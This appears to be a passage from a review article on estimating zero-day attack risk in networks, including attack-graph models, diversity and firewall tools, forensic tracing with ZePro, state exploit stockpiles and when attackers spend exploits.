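Since the main nodes are machines and not exploits, the analyst doesn't have to guess the zero-day's preconditions and effects. The zero-day becomes one more option at an attack node.

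Li tested the method on an invented network with four assets: an operator's control screen, a workstation, and two controllers that run the equipment. Five common weaknesses have exploitabilities between 0.6 and 0.8, converted from verbal ratings such as "high". Five defensive controls each halve the exploitability of the weakness they address. The overall safety requirement depends 30% on the control screen and 35% on each controller. With no controls and no zero-day, the model gives a 30.94% risk of violating the safety requirement.

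A zero-day that works 80% of the time raises the risk to 34.23% if it is on the control screen and 34.6% if it is on the workstation. The workstation is the worst place for a zero-day because an attacker can move from there to the controllers.

For the main result, Li sets the critical level at 30%. A workstation zero-day reaches this level at an exploitability of 31%. After the administrator deploys one particular control, the exploitability needed to reach it rises to 72% in Li's summary, or 74% in the technical paper. The paper's simpler opening example has an accepted risk of 27% and thresholds of 34% for a workstation and 10% for a controller.

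The 31% figure is misleading because the risk was already 30.94% before anyone added a zero-day, so the network had already failed the 30% test. Adding a zero-day with an exploitability of 31% makes the network look slightly safer.

This happens because the model's attackers are equally likely to choose each of their options, including doing nothing. If a machine has two known weaknesses with exploitabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the attacker's chance of success is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0)/3 = 0.5. A zero-day with an exploitability of 0.2 adds a fourth option and lowers the chance to (0.8 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.2)/4 = 0.425. The technical paper notes this effect and reports that a zero-day on the control screen adds risk only if its exploitability is above 49%. For the workstation, a straight line through the published figures gives a threshold of about 41%.

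An extra exploit should never leave an attacker worse off. If attackers always picked the option most likely to succeed, a zero-day in this example would make no difference until its exploitability passed 0.8. Li leaves modeling more intelligent attackers to future work.

The tests of several controls together use a stricter limit of 20%. The best single control addresses a weakness that the control screen and the workstation share. It reduced the risk by an average of 0.414, compared with 0.273 for a plan with three other controls. A plan with more controls therefore doesn't always give more tolerance than a plan with fewer, different ones. Adding a control to an existing plan can't make things worse in this model, because each control only lowers exploitabilities.

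With the best single control in place, the tolerance ranged from 23% on the workstation to 57% on one of the controllers. The system needed at least four of the five controls to withstand a zero-day that always worked, whichever single asset it affected.

That last result is probably the most useful. According to the technical paper, real zero-days are likely to have very high exploitability, and attackers can test an exploit before they use it. If an exploit works 90% of the time, raising the tolerance from 31% to 74% doesn't keep the system within its limit.

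The method also solves for the wrong unknown, the chance that the exploit works, which is the easiest of the four to guess. It assumes that the flaw exists, that the attacker has an exploit for it, and that the attacker chooses evenly among the available options, which fixes how often the exploit is used. An analyst could use the same calculation to solve for the chance that the attacker has an exploit, as in the database example. The published version also considers only one zero-day at a time.

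### Ranking designs without the probability

Administrators often need to know only which of two designs is safer, and sometimes the answer is the same whatever the probability is. In the database example, using two different products is never less safe than using one, because p² is never higher than p.

Other rankings do depend on p. In the earlier comparison, one network has a single path that needs one zero-day, and the other has twenty separate paths that need two each. The network with twenty paths is safer only when p is below about 5%, so the analyst just needs to decide whether p is more likely to be above or below that value.

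*Diversifying Network Services under Cost Constraints for Better Resilience against Unknown Attacks* (Borbor, Wang and colleagues, 2016) ranks designs by k, the smallest number of distinct zero-days an attacker needs, so it doesn't need an estimate of p. It looks for the combination of software that gives the highest k within a budget.

Their example network has four hosts, all running the same web server program, and k is 1. Three alternative programs are available, and switching a server to one of them costs 78, 12 or 34 units. With a budget of 78 units, an administrator could switch one server to the most expensive program and raise k to 2. Switching one server to each of the two cheaper programs costs 46 units and raises k to 3. Using all three alternatives costs 124 units and raises k to 4.

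Even in this small network, other services such as email and file transfer offer alternative routes, and the administrator may have a separate budget for each service. Borbor and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random combinations of software, keeps the better ones, and mixes and alters them to produce the next generation.

When they limited spending on web servers to 100 units, the algorithm found a solution with k = 3 that cost 90 units, but their earlier example reached k = 3 for 46. The algorithm maximises k and treats any cost within the budget as equally good, so an administrator should run it again with smaller budgets to see whether a cheaper plan achieves the same k.

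The result also depends heavily on the constraints. In another test with the same total budget of 124 units, spending on web servers could not exceed 80% of spending on ssh, and k rose only to 2.

For larger networks, Borbor and colleagues estimate k with a search like that of Albanese and colleagues. They judged its accuracy acceptable when the search kept at least four partial attacks at each node. Such a search can overestimate k. This is a particular problem when an optimiser uses the estimates to choose a design, because the design with the highest estimated k may have the largest error.

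They tested the approach on artificial networks made in much the same way as those of Zhang and colleagues. Adding more alternative programs raised k further, but in a network of 91 hosts the benefit levelled off at about 13 alternatives. The gain was smaller in larger networks and in networks where outsiders could attack more services directly. A later journal version by Borbor, Wang and colleagues (2019) also relied on simulations.

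Borbor and colleagues assume that different programs never share a flaw. Their method, like k-zero-day safety in general, treats all programs as equally likely to be exploited. The cheapest way to raise k could therefore be to replace a carefully tested web server with an obscure one, and the model would show only an improvement in security.

In *Pro-ZD*, Basta, Ben Hmida and colleagues (2026) rank individual connections instead of whole designs. They reason that an attacker who can't connect to a machine can't exploit its flaws over the network, whether or not anyone knows about them. Their system therefore doesn't model zero-days. It looks for connections that the firewall allows but that expose critical assets, and changes the firewall's rules to block them.

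The organisation first writes rules about which kinds of machine should communicate, for example that web servers may connect to application servers. Any allowed connection that doesn't fit these rules is non-compliant. The system treats a path to a critical asset as easy to exploit if it has fewer than four connections and at least two of them are non-compliant.

A graph neural network learns to recognise such paths. It builds a description of each node from the nodes around it, so it can process a changed or new network without retraining. A second model labels each connection as critical or safe by combining the result with other features, such as the number of open ports and the importance of the machines at each end.

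Basta and colleagues tested this on the networks of a law firm and a university, with 221 and 370 nodes, and on two artificial networks with about 865 nodes each. Accuracy was 92% and 100% on the real networks and 97% and 99% on the artificial ones. When they trained the system on one network and tested it on another, accuracy was between 88% and 99%.

The 92% may be too high. The published counts of correct and incorrect labels for the smaller real network give 88%. On the usual reading of those counts, the system missed 45 of 239 critical connections.

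The organisations' security teams supplied the correct answers by labelling the connections they would want to block. The administrators also defined what counted as an easily exploited path. High accuracy therefore shows that the system can reproduce the administrators' judgement, not that it can predict where attackers will use zero-days. The experiments also don't measure how blocking the connections affects normal work.

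Pro-ZD quickly applies a sensible policy in a network that keeps changing, which is useful even without an estimate of p. But it assumes that the firewall works, whereas k-zero-day safety allows for a flaw in the firewall itself, which could reopen a blocked connection.

### Finding a zero-day by its traces

In *Using Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Identification of Zero-Day Attack Paths*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2018) use a Bayesian network to investigate attacks that have already happened. They reason that an attacker rarely has a zero-day for every step, so ordinary security tools should detect some of the steps that don't use one. The defender can then look for what connects the detected steps.

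The ZePro system records system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to read a file or open a network connection. Programs can hardly avoid making these calls, so the record includes malicious activity even if nobody recognises it as malicious.

ZePro turns the record into a graph whose nodes are processes (running programs), files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections). Each edge follows the flow of information. If a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process, because an infected file could infect the process. If the process writes to a file, the edge runs the other way. Network connections join the graphs of different machines.

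This simple graph causes two problems for a Bayesian network. Suppose process A reads file 1 and starts process C, which then writes to file 1. The edges form a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain. The graph also doesn't record the order of events. If process B writes to file 2 and only later reads file 3, the graph still has a path by which file 3 could have infected file 2, although the timing makes that impossible.

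Sun and colleagues solve both problems by splitting each object into time-stamped versions called instances. An object gets a new instance whenever it receives information from another object. When process C writes to file 1, the edge leads to a second instance of file 1, so there is no loop. When process B reads file 3, the edge leads to a second instance of process B, while file 2 depends only on the first instance.

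The probability that a new instance is infected depends on the previous instance of the same object and on the source of the new information:

| Previous instance | Source | Probability that the new instance is infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected | Infected or not | 1 |
| Not infected | Infected | 0.9 |
| Not infected | Not infected | 0.0001 |

The first row assumes that nobody cleans up an infection during the period. The 0.9 is the contact infection rate. The 0.0001 works like a leak probability and covers infections from outside the recorded data.

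The analyst then enters alerts into the network as evidence. If an investigator has confirmed that an object is infected, the analyst sets that instance to infected. For a less reliable alert, the analyst adds a node that accounts for the sensor's errors. *Towards Probabilistic Identification of Zero-day Attack Paths*, an earlier conference paper by Sun, Dai and colleagues, gives the example of a sensor that detects 90% of infections and raises a false alarm for 15% of uninfected objects. An alert from this sensor multiplies the odds of infection by 0.9/0.15 = 6, which would raise a 1% probability of infection to just under 6%.

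Finally, ZePro maps the likely attack by keeping every instance with a probability of at least 80%, along with any instance that lies between two of these.

### The test attacks

Sun and colleagues built a small test network and attacked it. They guessed a key to get into an ssh server, used a configuration error to put a malicious file on a file server, and waited for a workstation to download and run it. The file exploited a flaw in the workstation's Linux kernel in one experiment and a flaw in a program that compresses executable files in the other.

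Real zero-days were unavailable, so the experiment used published flaws as if they were unknown. The kernel flaw became public in 2009, so the assumed date was 31 December 2008. The configuration error also counted as an unknown flaw because the vulnerability scanner had not reported it.

In the kernel experiment, three machines made 143,120 system calls in 40 minutes. After removing repetitive and irrelevant activity, ZePro produced a Bayesian network with 1,853 nodes. The following table shows how the probability of infection changed for three of them as alerts arrived:

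| Latest alert | Login process on the ssh server | Malicious file on the file server | Copy of the file on the workstation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.57% | 0.54% | 0.51% |
| Key guessing on the ssh server | 79.13% | 46.54% | 37.75% |
| Suspicious new file on the workstation | 79.13% | 46.94% | 38.34% |
| Change to the workstation's list of accounts | 80.76% | 75.63% | 79.56% |
| Change to the workstation's password file | 80.77% | 75.65% | 79.59% |

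The file server raised no alerts, but ZePro still identified the malicious file there because the file connects the suspicious activity on the other two machines. The two copies of the file never reach 80%, but they lie between objects that do.

The map also contained clues to the unknown flaws. One was a shared directory on the file server that the ssh server should not have been able to write to, which revealed the configuration error. Another was an unusual area of memory on the workstation that the kernel exploit relies on. An investigator would still have to recognise what these clues meant.

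Patrol, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, follows every connection from a suspicious object without calculating probabilities. In the kernel experiment, Patrol's map contained 175 of the 913 objects in the original graph, and ZePro's contained 77. In the experiment with the compression program, the two maps contained 60 and 61 objects. Unlike ZePro, Patrol also needs a library of patterns from known attacks to separate real attack paths from innocent ones.

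Two staged attacks are too few to measure accuracy, and Sun and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. They did test what would happen if the last alert in the table were false. With all the other alerts present, the probability for one process on the workstation changed only from 81.3% to 81.13%. This was an easy test because that alert had added almost nothing. The last two alerts came from the same event, the attacker adding a new user account. A false alert about the list of accounts would have been a harder test, since that alert roughly doubled the probabilities on the workstation.

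The analyst must also choose the contact infection rate. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 made little difference, but lowering it to 0.5 changed the probabilities considerably. Sun and colleagues suggest lowering the 80% threshold to compensate, so the output works better as a ranking of suspicious objects than as a set of true probabilities.

Recording system calls slowed each machine by 15% to 20%, which may be too much for a busy server. The analysis runs on a separate computer. For the 40 minutes of data from three machines, building the network took about 27 seconds, calculating the probabilities took 1.6 seconds and finding the attack path took 59 seconds.

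Sun and colleagues estimate that 512 processors could find the attack paths in a network of 10,000 machines in 6.3 minutes. They assume that the time grows in proportion to the number of machines, which is reasonable if most machines don't communicate with one another. But the time to find the paths grows with the square of the size of a connected graph. If all 10,000 machines formed a single connected graph, the same processors would need about two weeks.

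### What evidence can and cannot replace

ZePro can't forecast a zero-day attack, because it has nothing to analyse until the attacker acts. It also needs an alert to start from. In the first row of the table, the infected objects all have probabilities of about 0.5%, even though the data already contains the full attack. An attacker who triggers no alerts would stay hidden among normal activity. Sun and colleagues consider this very unlikely, since every step would have to evade detection. They also note that ZePro may find only part of an attack that lasts longer than the recorded period, so an intruder who waits weeks between steps could be hard to trace.

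Evidence of one attack can improve a forecast of the next. In the diversity model of Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who can reach a machine exploits a given product on it with probability 0.072. If investigators find that the attacker has already used a zero-day against that product elsewhere in the network, the probability of the parent node shared by all machines with the product rises from 0.08 to 1. This raises the probability of exploitation to 0.9 on every other reachable machine with the product, until the administrator patches, isolates or replaces it.

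## What do states hold, and when do they use it?

Investigators can set the probability that an attacker has a given exploit to 1 only after the attacker has used it. Before then, an analyst has to judge which exploits a well-funded attacker holds and whether that attacker would use them on this target. Most public data cover only exploits that someone caught in use.

### Zero-days caught in use

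*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, gives the fullest yearly count of exploited zero-days. It counts a flaw as a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. Attackers used 90 such flaws in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023.

Google linked 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. The table combines its figures with the breakdown in SecurityWeek (2026):

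| Type of attacker | Zero-days in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 (3 of them "likely") |
| State espionage groups | 15 (3 of them "likely") |
| Criminals seeking money | 9 |
| Unknown | 48 |

Surveillance vendors sell spyware, mostly to governments, so the first two rows both describe states to some degree. In 2025, Google attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to states' own espionage groups for the first time. Among those groups, hackers linked to China used at least 10 zero-days, twice as many as in 2024.

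The count of detected zero-days used by North Korean groups fell from five in 2024 to none in 2025. It seems unlikely that the groups lost the ability to find or buy exploits within a year. More probably, they used fewer zero-days or nobody detected the ones they used, and the count is consistent with either explanation.

Forty-three of the 90 flaws were in enterprise technology, the highest number so far, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups targeted these products and edge devices, the machines between a company's network and the internet. Edge devices usually can't run intrusion-detection software, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 edge-device zero-days is too low. The pattern supports treating a firewall as a host that an attacker can compromise, as k-zero-day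 safety does.

The number of flaws also differs from the number of operations. Several attacks on phones in 2025 chained three or more flaws to reach one goal, while other attackers needed only one flaw because they settled for access to a single app.

Google reported an average of 11 zero-days a month from January to August 2026, or about 88 in total, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

### How a state builds a stockpile

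States find some flaws themselves. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the US government as one of the earliest and most prolific users of offensive cyber capabilities, partly because it discovered and exploited zero-days. It also gets flaws from contractors, foreign partner governments and private sellers, according to the news site Zero Day (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*).

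Most of the exploit trade is secretive, and prices are hard to confirm. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites reports that the most valuable exploits sold for more than $100,000 and that the US government was the biggest buyer. By 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero was advertising payments of up to $20 million for a complete set of exploits against an iPhone or Android phone.

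A seller may supply the same exploit to several customers, in which case their holdings are not independent. A careless attack by one customer can expose the exploit for all of them, so none of them controls how long it lasts. Attackers also share exploits with each other, and Charrier and colleagues think Chinese espionage groups have become better at this.

Chinese law gives the state a further source of vulnerabilities. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one run by China's main civilian intelligence service. The rule gives the state a chance to see flaws before a patch exists,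 though it doesn't prove that Chinese hackers exploit them. Because the manufacturer already knows about each flaw, an exploit for it may soon stop working, which is a reason to use it quickly.

Theft can also add to a stockpile. In a 2025 campaign that used malware called BRICKSTORM, hackers linked to China broke into technology companies and stole intellectual property, potentially including source code and development documents. Charrier and colleagues warn that the hackers could search this material for new flaws and use them against the companies' customers. In a Bayesian attack graph, such a theft is evidence about every product built from the stolen code, so it should raise the probability of all their shared parent nodes together.

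### What leaks and official figures reveal

Leaks have shown that intelligence agencies keep exploits for years. In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in Cisco firewalls. The files dated from 2013 or earlier, so the agency had probably held the exploit for about three years. In March 2017, WikiLeaks published CIA documents, in which Cisco found a flaw that affected more than 300 of its network switch models.

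Neither leak shows the size of a whole stockpile, because each covers only what was in the leaked files. The US government has published one set of official numbers. Under its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for their own operations. They disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years.

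The appendix doesn't give the number kept. Officials have said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that was true in 2023, they reviewed at most 43 and kept no more than four. But the ten reconsidered flaws came out of the reserve, more than twice the at most four that would have gone in. Either the reserve was shrinking or more flaws enter it than the 90% figure suggests.

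The process also has large exemptions. Zero Day explains that agencies don't have to submit flaws that they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or receive from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. These are two of the main ways to acquire exploits, so the published figures could show few retained flaws even if agencies held a large stockpile of purchased ones.

### Four zero-days in one operation

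Operation Triangulation shows how many exploits an attacker may spend on a few targets. In June 2023, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that spyware had infected its own employees' iPhones, and it found traces of the campaign from as early as 2019. The attack began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without any action by its owner. Kaspersky's researchers eventually identified four zero-days:

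1. A flaw in the way the phone handled fonts let the attackers run code.
2. A flaw in the kernel gave them access to the phone's memory.
3. An undocumented hardware feature let them bypass a protection around the kernel.
4. A flaw in the Safari browser let them run the next stage of the attack, which installed the spyware.

The attackers checked that they had reached the right phone before using the Safari exploit. Kaspersky did not name a culprit, but Russia's security service blamed the NSA and accused Apple of cooperating, which Apple denied.

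The attackers took an unusual risk by targeting Kaspersky, whose business is finding malware. The company noticed suspicious traffic on its own wireless network, and its investigation led to patches for all four flaws. The attackers presumably thought the information on those phones was worth that risk. Such a choice would be hard to predict from their behaviour towards ordinary companies.

### The case that zero-days are overrated

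In his 2016 talk *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, Rob Joyce, who then led the NSA's hacking unit, argued that states rarely need zero-days and don't use them as a "skeleton key" to every network. He said that persistence and focus would get an attacker into a big corporate network, and that routes other than zero-days were easier, less risky and often more productive.

His examples make the argument persuasive. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), his unit studied networks until it knew them better than the people who ran them. Attackers could get in through infected email attachments, malicious websites, removable drives or published flaws that nobody had patched. They found administrators' passwords in scripts, and logged warnings that nobody had read. When NSA testers returned to a network two years after reporting its weaknesses,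 many of those weaknesses remained.

An attacker who can wait for a temporary opening also has little reason to risk a zero-day. Motherboard reported his examples of a business that briefly gives a supplier remote access to fix some software and an employee's laptop on which children had installed games the night before.

Joyce also said that the NSA held very few zero-days. Outsiders can't check this, and he was speaking publicly for a secretive agency. Fortune (2016) noted that he said nothing about his unit's ability to insert malicious code into ordinary internet traffic. But his account of how attackers get in could be right even if the stockpile is large, because an agency with hundreds of exploits could still prefer to use stolen passwords.

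Recent data partly support him. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those that attackers have exploited. Attackers had exploited 23% of them on or before the day the flaw was published, down from 29% in 2025, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Another 30% had been public for more than a year before any evidence of exploitation appeared.

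Google's figures for 2026 look very different, averaging 11 zero-days out of 18 exploited flaws a month, or about 61%. One reason is that Google counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the period, according to Greig (2026), which excludes older ones. VulnCheck's list is also much longer, and a third of it concerns content management systems for websites, including many small plugins that a spy agency would seldom need.

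Older evidence also counts against Joyce's claim. Of the 15 flaws that the NSA and other agencies listed as most routinely exploited in 2023, 11 began as zero-days, according to Intelligence Community News' *CISA, NSA, and partners release report of top vulnerabilities*. But attackers often keep using an exploit long after the patch, so most victims may not have faced a zero-day.

Joyce was talking about intrusions, but these sources count exploited flaws. A flaw that a spy uses against one embassy adds as much to the total as one that criminals use against 10,000 websites, and a break-in with a stolen password adds nothing. His claim still looks right for a typical large company. It is less convincing for a network that patches quickly and has closed the easy routes, because an attacker there would need a zero-day.

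### When to spend an exploit

Axelrod and Iliev model the decision that Joyce's argument leaves open, which is when an attacker should use an exploit instead of saving it. They call whatever gets the attacker into a particular target a resource. It may be one zero-day, several in a chain, or a combination of exploits and help from an insider. Three things determine the best time to use it:

- Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
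- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it now.
- The stakes, s, are what the attacker could gain from using it in the current period. The attacker knows today's stakes but only the distribution of future ones.

The best policy is to choose a threshold T and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. With G(T) as the average gain on those occasions, and w as the discount applied to gains one period later, the value of the resource is

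V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w · (P − S)].

The numerator is the average gain per period while the resource lasts. The term with P − S in the denominator accounts for the value lost by using the resource, since use makes it less likely to survive.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by rolling a die each year. If P is 0.8, S is 0.4 and w is 0.9, an attacker who acts on a roll of 3 or more does so two-thirds of the time and gains an average of 4.5 each time, so V = 3/(0.28 + 0.24) = 5.77. Acting on every roll gives 5.47, and waiting for a 6 gives 2.94.

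Greater persistence (P) favours waiting. When stealth (S) is half of persistence, the best threshold for using the resource rises from 1 at P = 0.1 to 4 at P = 1. Greater stealth favours using the resource sooner, because the attacker can probably use it again. With P fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 at S = 0.1 to 1 at S = 0.7.

If the stakes never change, the attacker gains nothing by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev expect this to be true of criminals who steal credit card data. A 2025 case is consistent with this. An extortion group exploited a zero-day in Oracle's business software weeks before a patch was available, then sent large numbers of threatening emails to executives at the affected companies. The stakes vary much more for states, since a war or diplomatic crisis may matter far more than anything in a normal year.

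The evidence for the model is fairly weak. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to four cases, one of which concerns Chinese rare-earth exports, not hacking. They say Stuxnet probably had low persistence because it relied on four zero-days, which would explain why the attackers used it quickly. For routine Chinese espionage, they suggest the attackers may have expected either low persistence or high stealth. Without independent measurements of persistence and stealth, the model can fit almost any timing after the fact. It is more useful for working out what a rational attacker would do under stated assumptions.

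### A rare and very valuable target

In this invented example, the best available target in a normal year is worth 1 to the attacker. Each year there is a 5% chance that a target worth 100 becomes available instead.

Published averages give rough values for persistence and stealth. RAND's average exploit life of 6.9 years corresponds to a persistence of about 0.87, if the yearly risk of losing an exploit is constant. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, which corresponds to a stealth of about 0.31. That average covers only discovered attacks, so careful attackers may stay hidden longer.

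With w = 0.9, the exploit is worth about 8 if the attacker uses it every year and about 21 if the attacker saves it for the valuable target, so the attacker should leave ordinary targets alone. The owner of an ordinary network would then see no attacks with this exploit, and the owner of the valuable one would see none until the stakes were high enough for the attacker to use it. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their exposure by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

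The valuable target has only about a 29% chance of becoming available before an exploit saved in this way stops working, so roughly seven in ten such exploits would expire unused and never appear in any count.

The result depends on how long exploits last. With stealth at 0.31, saving the exploit is better if persistence is above about 0.44, or an average life of around 15 months. Axelrod and Iliev predict that a larger market for zero-days will lower persistence because other people will find the same flaws sooner. They expect attackers to respond by using exploits earlier and for lower stakes. Faster discovery with AI should have the same effect. Chains of exploits are less persistent than single ones. If four flaws each have a persistence of 0.87 and fail independently, the chain's persistence is only 0.57.

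Waiting to use an exploit makes sense only if the opportunity comes rarely. If a target is equally valuable every year, an attacker who already has a suitable exploit has no reason to wait, unless they expect the target to become more valuable or want to save the exploit for a better use. For such a target, the probability of use given possession may be close to 1 from the start.

The size of the stockpile also affects when an attacker should use an exploit. Axelrod and Iliev consider one resource at a time, but an attacker with ten exploits for the same firewall loses little by using one. That attacker can set a much lower threshold for use than one with a single exploit.

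They also don't include the easier methods that Joyce described. An attacker who could use those methods gains only the extra chance of success that the zero-day provides. Suppose a target is worth 100, a zero-day would succeed 95% of the time, and phishing or an old flaw would succeed 80% of the time. The zero-day then adds only 15 to the expected gain, and the attacker may prefer to save it. If the defender closes the easy routes and the other methods succeed only 10% of the time, the zero-day adds 85.

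## Do these models capture a state that already holds exploits?

The diversity model of Zhang and colleagues gives an attacker an 8% chance of being able to exploit any given product, independently of every other product. But the evidence on real stockpiles suggests that a few intelligence agencies and exploit sellers hold many zero-days, while most criminals hold none. Averaging over all these attackers can give the right probability for each product and still give a badly wrong one for an attack that exploits several products.

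Some security researchers make a more basic objection, that probability doesn't apply to a deliberate attack. A state knows which exploits it has and decides when to use them, so nothing about the attack is random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the defender is still uncertain. They compare the attack to a software bug, which causes a failure whenever a certain input arrives, although nobody can predict when it will arrive. In both cases, a probability can express how strongly someone believes a failure will happen.

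They concede that estimating such a probability may be very hard. Large crowds of vandals leave plenty of data, but they call statistical extrapolation "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments. Any probability for a state is therefore mostly a matter of judgement. The models can still be useful if their results follow correctly from that judgement.

### Exploits come in stockpiles

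In this invented example, 10% of attackers are stocked, meaning that each of them has an exploit for any given product with probability 0.8. The other 90% have no exploits at all. The average probability for each product is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, the same as in the model of Zhang and colleagues. The table shows the probability that an attacker has every exploit needed for an attack, leaving aside the chance that an exploit fails:

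| Different products the attacker must exploit | Independent, 0.08 each | Random attacker from the mixed population | Stocked attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.0064 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.000512 | 0.0512 | 0.512 |

For an attack that needs three exploits, the independent model underestimates the probability by a factor of 100 for the mixed population and by a factor of 1,000 for a stocked attacker. An attacker who has one of the exploits must be stocked, and so probably has the others too.

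Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of error. They apply it to two intrusion detectors that may both miss the same attack, but it works equally well for two exploits that the same attacker may hold:

P(holds both) = p₁p₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities for the two products, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities for a particular attacker. The covariance is positive if attackers who are likely to have one exploit are also likely to have the other. In the example, the covariance is 0.0576, which is nine times p₁p₂ (0.0064), and the two add up to 0.064.

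The formula comes from research on software reliability. Experiments showed that when separate teams wrote the same program, the versions' failures were strongly correlated. Engineers had hoped the failures would be independent, so that two versions that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million. Systems with several versions were still much more reliable on average than single versions, but much less reliable than they would have been if the failures were independent.

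Diversity helps even less in the mixed population. Making the attacker exploit three different products instead of one lowers the probability of success by about a third, from 0.08 to 0.0512. Under the independent model, the probability would fall by a factor of 156.

An analyst can fix this by conditioning the graph on the type of attacker. One way is to add a node for the attacker's type and make it a parent of each product's shared parent node. A simpler way is to run the graph separately for each type and report the results side by side. Littlewood and Strigini show that the covariance between two exploits within a type is zero, which removes the problem for that pair, if all attackers of that type are equally likely to hold the first exploit or all are equally likely to hold the second.

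Broad types may not meet this condition. Suppose half of the stocked attackers have an exploit for every product, and the other half have one for each product independently with probability 0.6. The average probability per product is still 0.8, but the probability of having all three exploits rises from 0.512 to (1 + 0.6³)/2 = 0.608. The analyst would then need to split the type again.

Earlier work modelled attackers' capabilities by giving the graph's starting node a probability below 1. Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that this describes only a subjective average of different kinds of attackers. They also show that it changes how the graph responds to evidence. With the starting node at 0.7, finding one compromised machine raised the probability of compromise for every other machine, including one on a separate route. They call this misleading because nothing suggested that the attacker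 had taken that route or become better at attacking that machine. They fix the starting node at 1 instead.

Reporting each type separately answers the objection about averages. The objection about evidence seems right for published flaws, which almost anyone can exploit, but not for zero-days. If investigators in the example find that an intruder has used one zero-day, they know the intruder is stocked, so the probability that the intruder has an exploit for any other given product should rise from 0.08 to 0.8. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it stays at 0.08 because the parent nodes of different products are independent.

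The analyst can't learn from conditioning what share of attackers already hold exploits or how many they have. The share matters little, though, if at least one state that holds exploits definitely wants the asset. The defender then has to plan for the last column of the table rather than for an average that includes petty criminals.

### Attackers choose a route that fits their exploits

The probability of success along one path applies to an attacker who commits to that path in advance. A real attacker can choose a path that needs only the exploits they already have.

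Suppose ten different products face the internet, and an exploit for any one of them gets an attacker past the first barrier. At p = 0.08 each, the probability that the attacker has at least one exploit is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.57. An analyst who includes only one of the ten products in the model gets 0.08.

A Bayesian attack graph can represent this choice with an OR link if the analyst lists every alternative. This is difficult in practice because the standard placeholder leaves out client software, stolen credentials and several other routes.

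A model that lists every alternative still gives the wrong probability if it treats them as independent, as *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) does when it combines exploits that lead to the same condition. In the mixed population, 90% of attackers have no exploit for any of the ten products, and the other 10%, the stocked attackers, almost certainly have at least one. The probability that a random attacker has at least one is therefore about 0.10, whereas assuming independence gives 0.57.

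Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk when any one of several exploits is enough, and understates it when the attacker needs all of them. Real networks combine both cases. If an attacker must pass three barriers in a row, each with its own ten alternative products, the independent model gives a success probability of 0.57³, or about 0.18. The probability is about 0.10 for a random attacker from the mixed population and almost 1 for a stocked attacker.

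Attackers can also choose between different methods. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses on the internet and can keep the service running as long as one of them works. Damaging the buildings that house all 13 servers takes about 13 times the effort of damaging one, and guessing a separate password for each server scales the same way. If all the servers share a software flaw, an attacker who has exploited it on one can attack the other 12 with almost no extra effort. An attacker may even be able to subvert the whole group by corrupting one server, in which case having 13 servers gives the attacker more places to start. An average over these methods is a poor guide, because the attacker decides which one to use.

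A state can also study a target's software for flaws and wait. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the probability of exploiting a flaw doesn't change during an attack. They argue that it changes over days or weeks, so an analyst can recalculate the graph from time to time. This works for tracking today's risk from published flaws, but not for estimating how likely a patient attacker is to get in at some point in the next five years.

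Suppose a state has an 8% chance each year of getting a new exploit for a given product, independently of other products and years, and uses each exploit before it stops working. The probability of getting at least one exploit for a single product within five years is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. For a barrier with ten alternative products, the probability of getting an exploit for at least one of them within three years is about 92%.

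Zhang and colleagues' simulations of changing software include some of this. Their attackers learn about the network over time, for instance from failed attacks. When the software changed daily, no attack succeeded in the first 15 days, while the attackers were still developing their exploits. The success rate then jumped and changed little after about day 20, because each attacker could exploit only a fixed set of products. A state can enlarge that set by finding or buying more exploits.

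The best reply is to include every alternative and calculate the risk over a stated period. This requires estimating how often the attacker gets new exploits, which is at least as hard as estimating how many they have now. It also requires assumptions about how the defender will patch and replace software in that time. These changes will stop some exploits from working, but new products may bring new flaws.

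### How many zero-days would burden a state?

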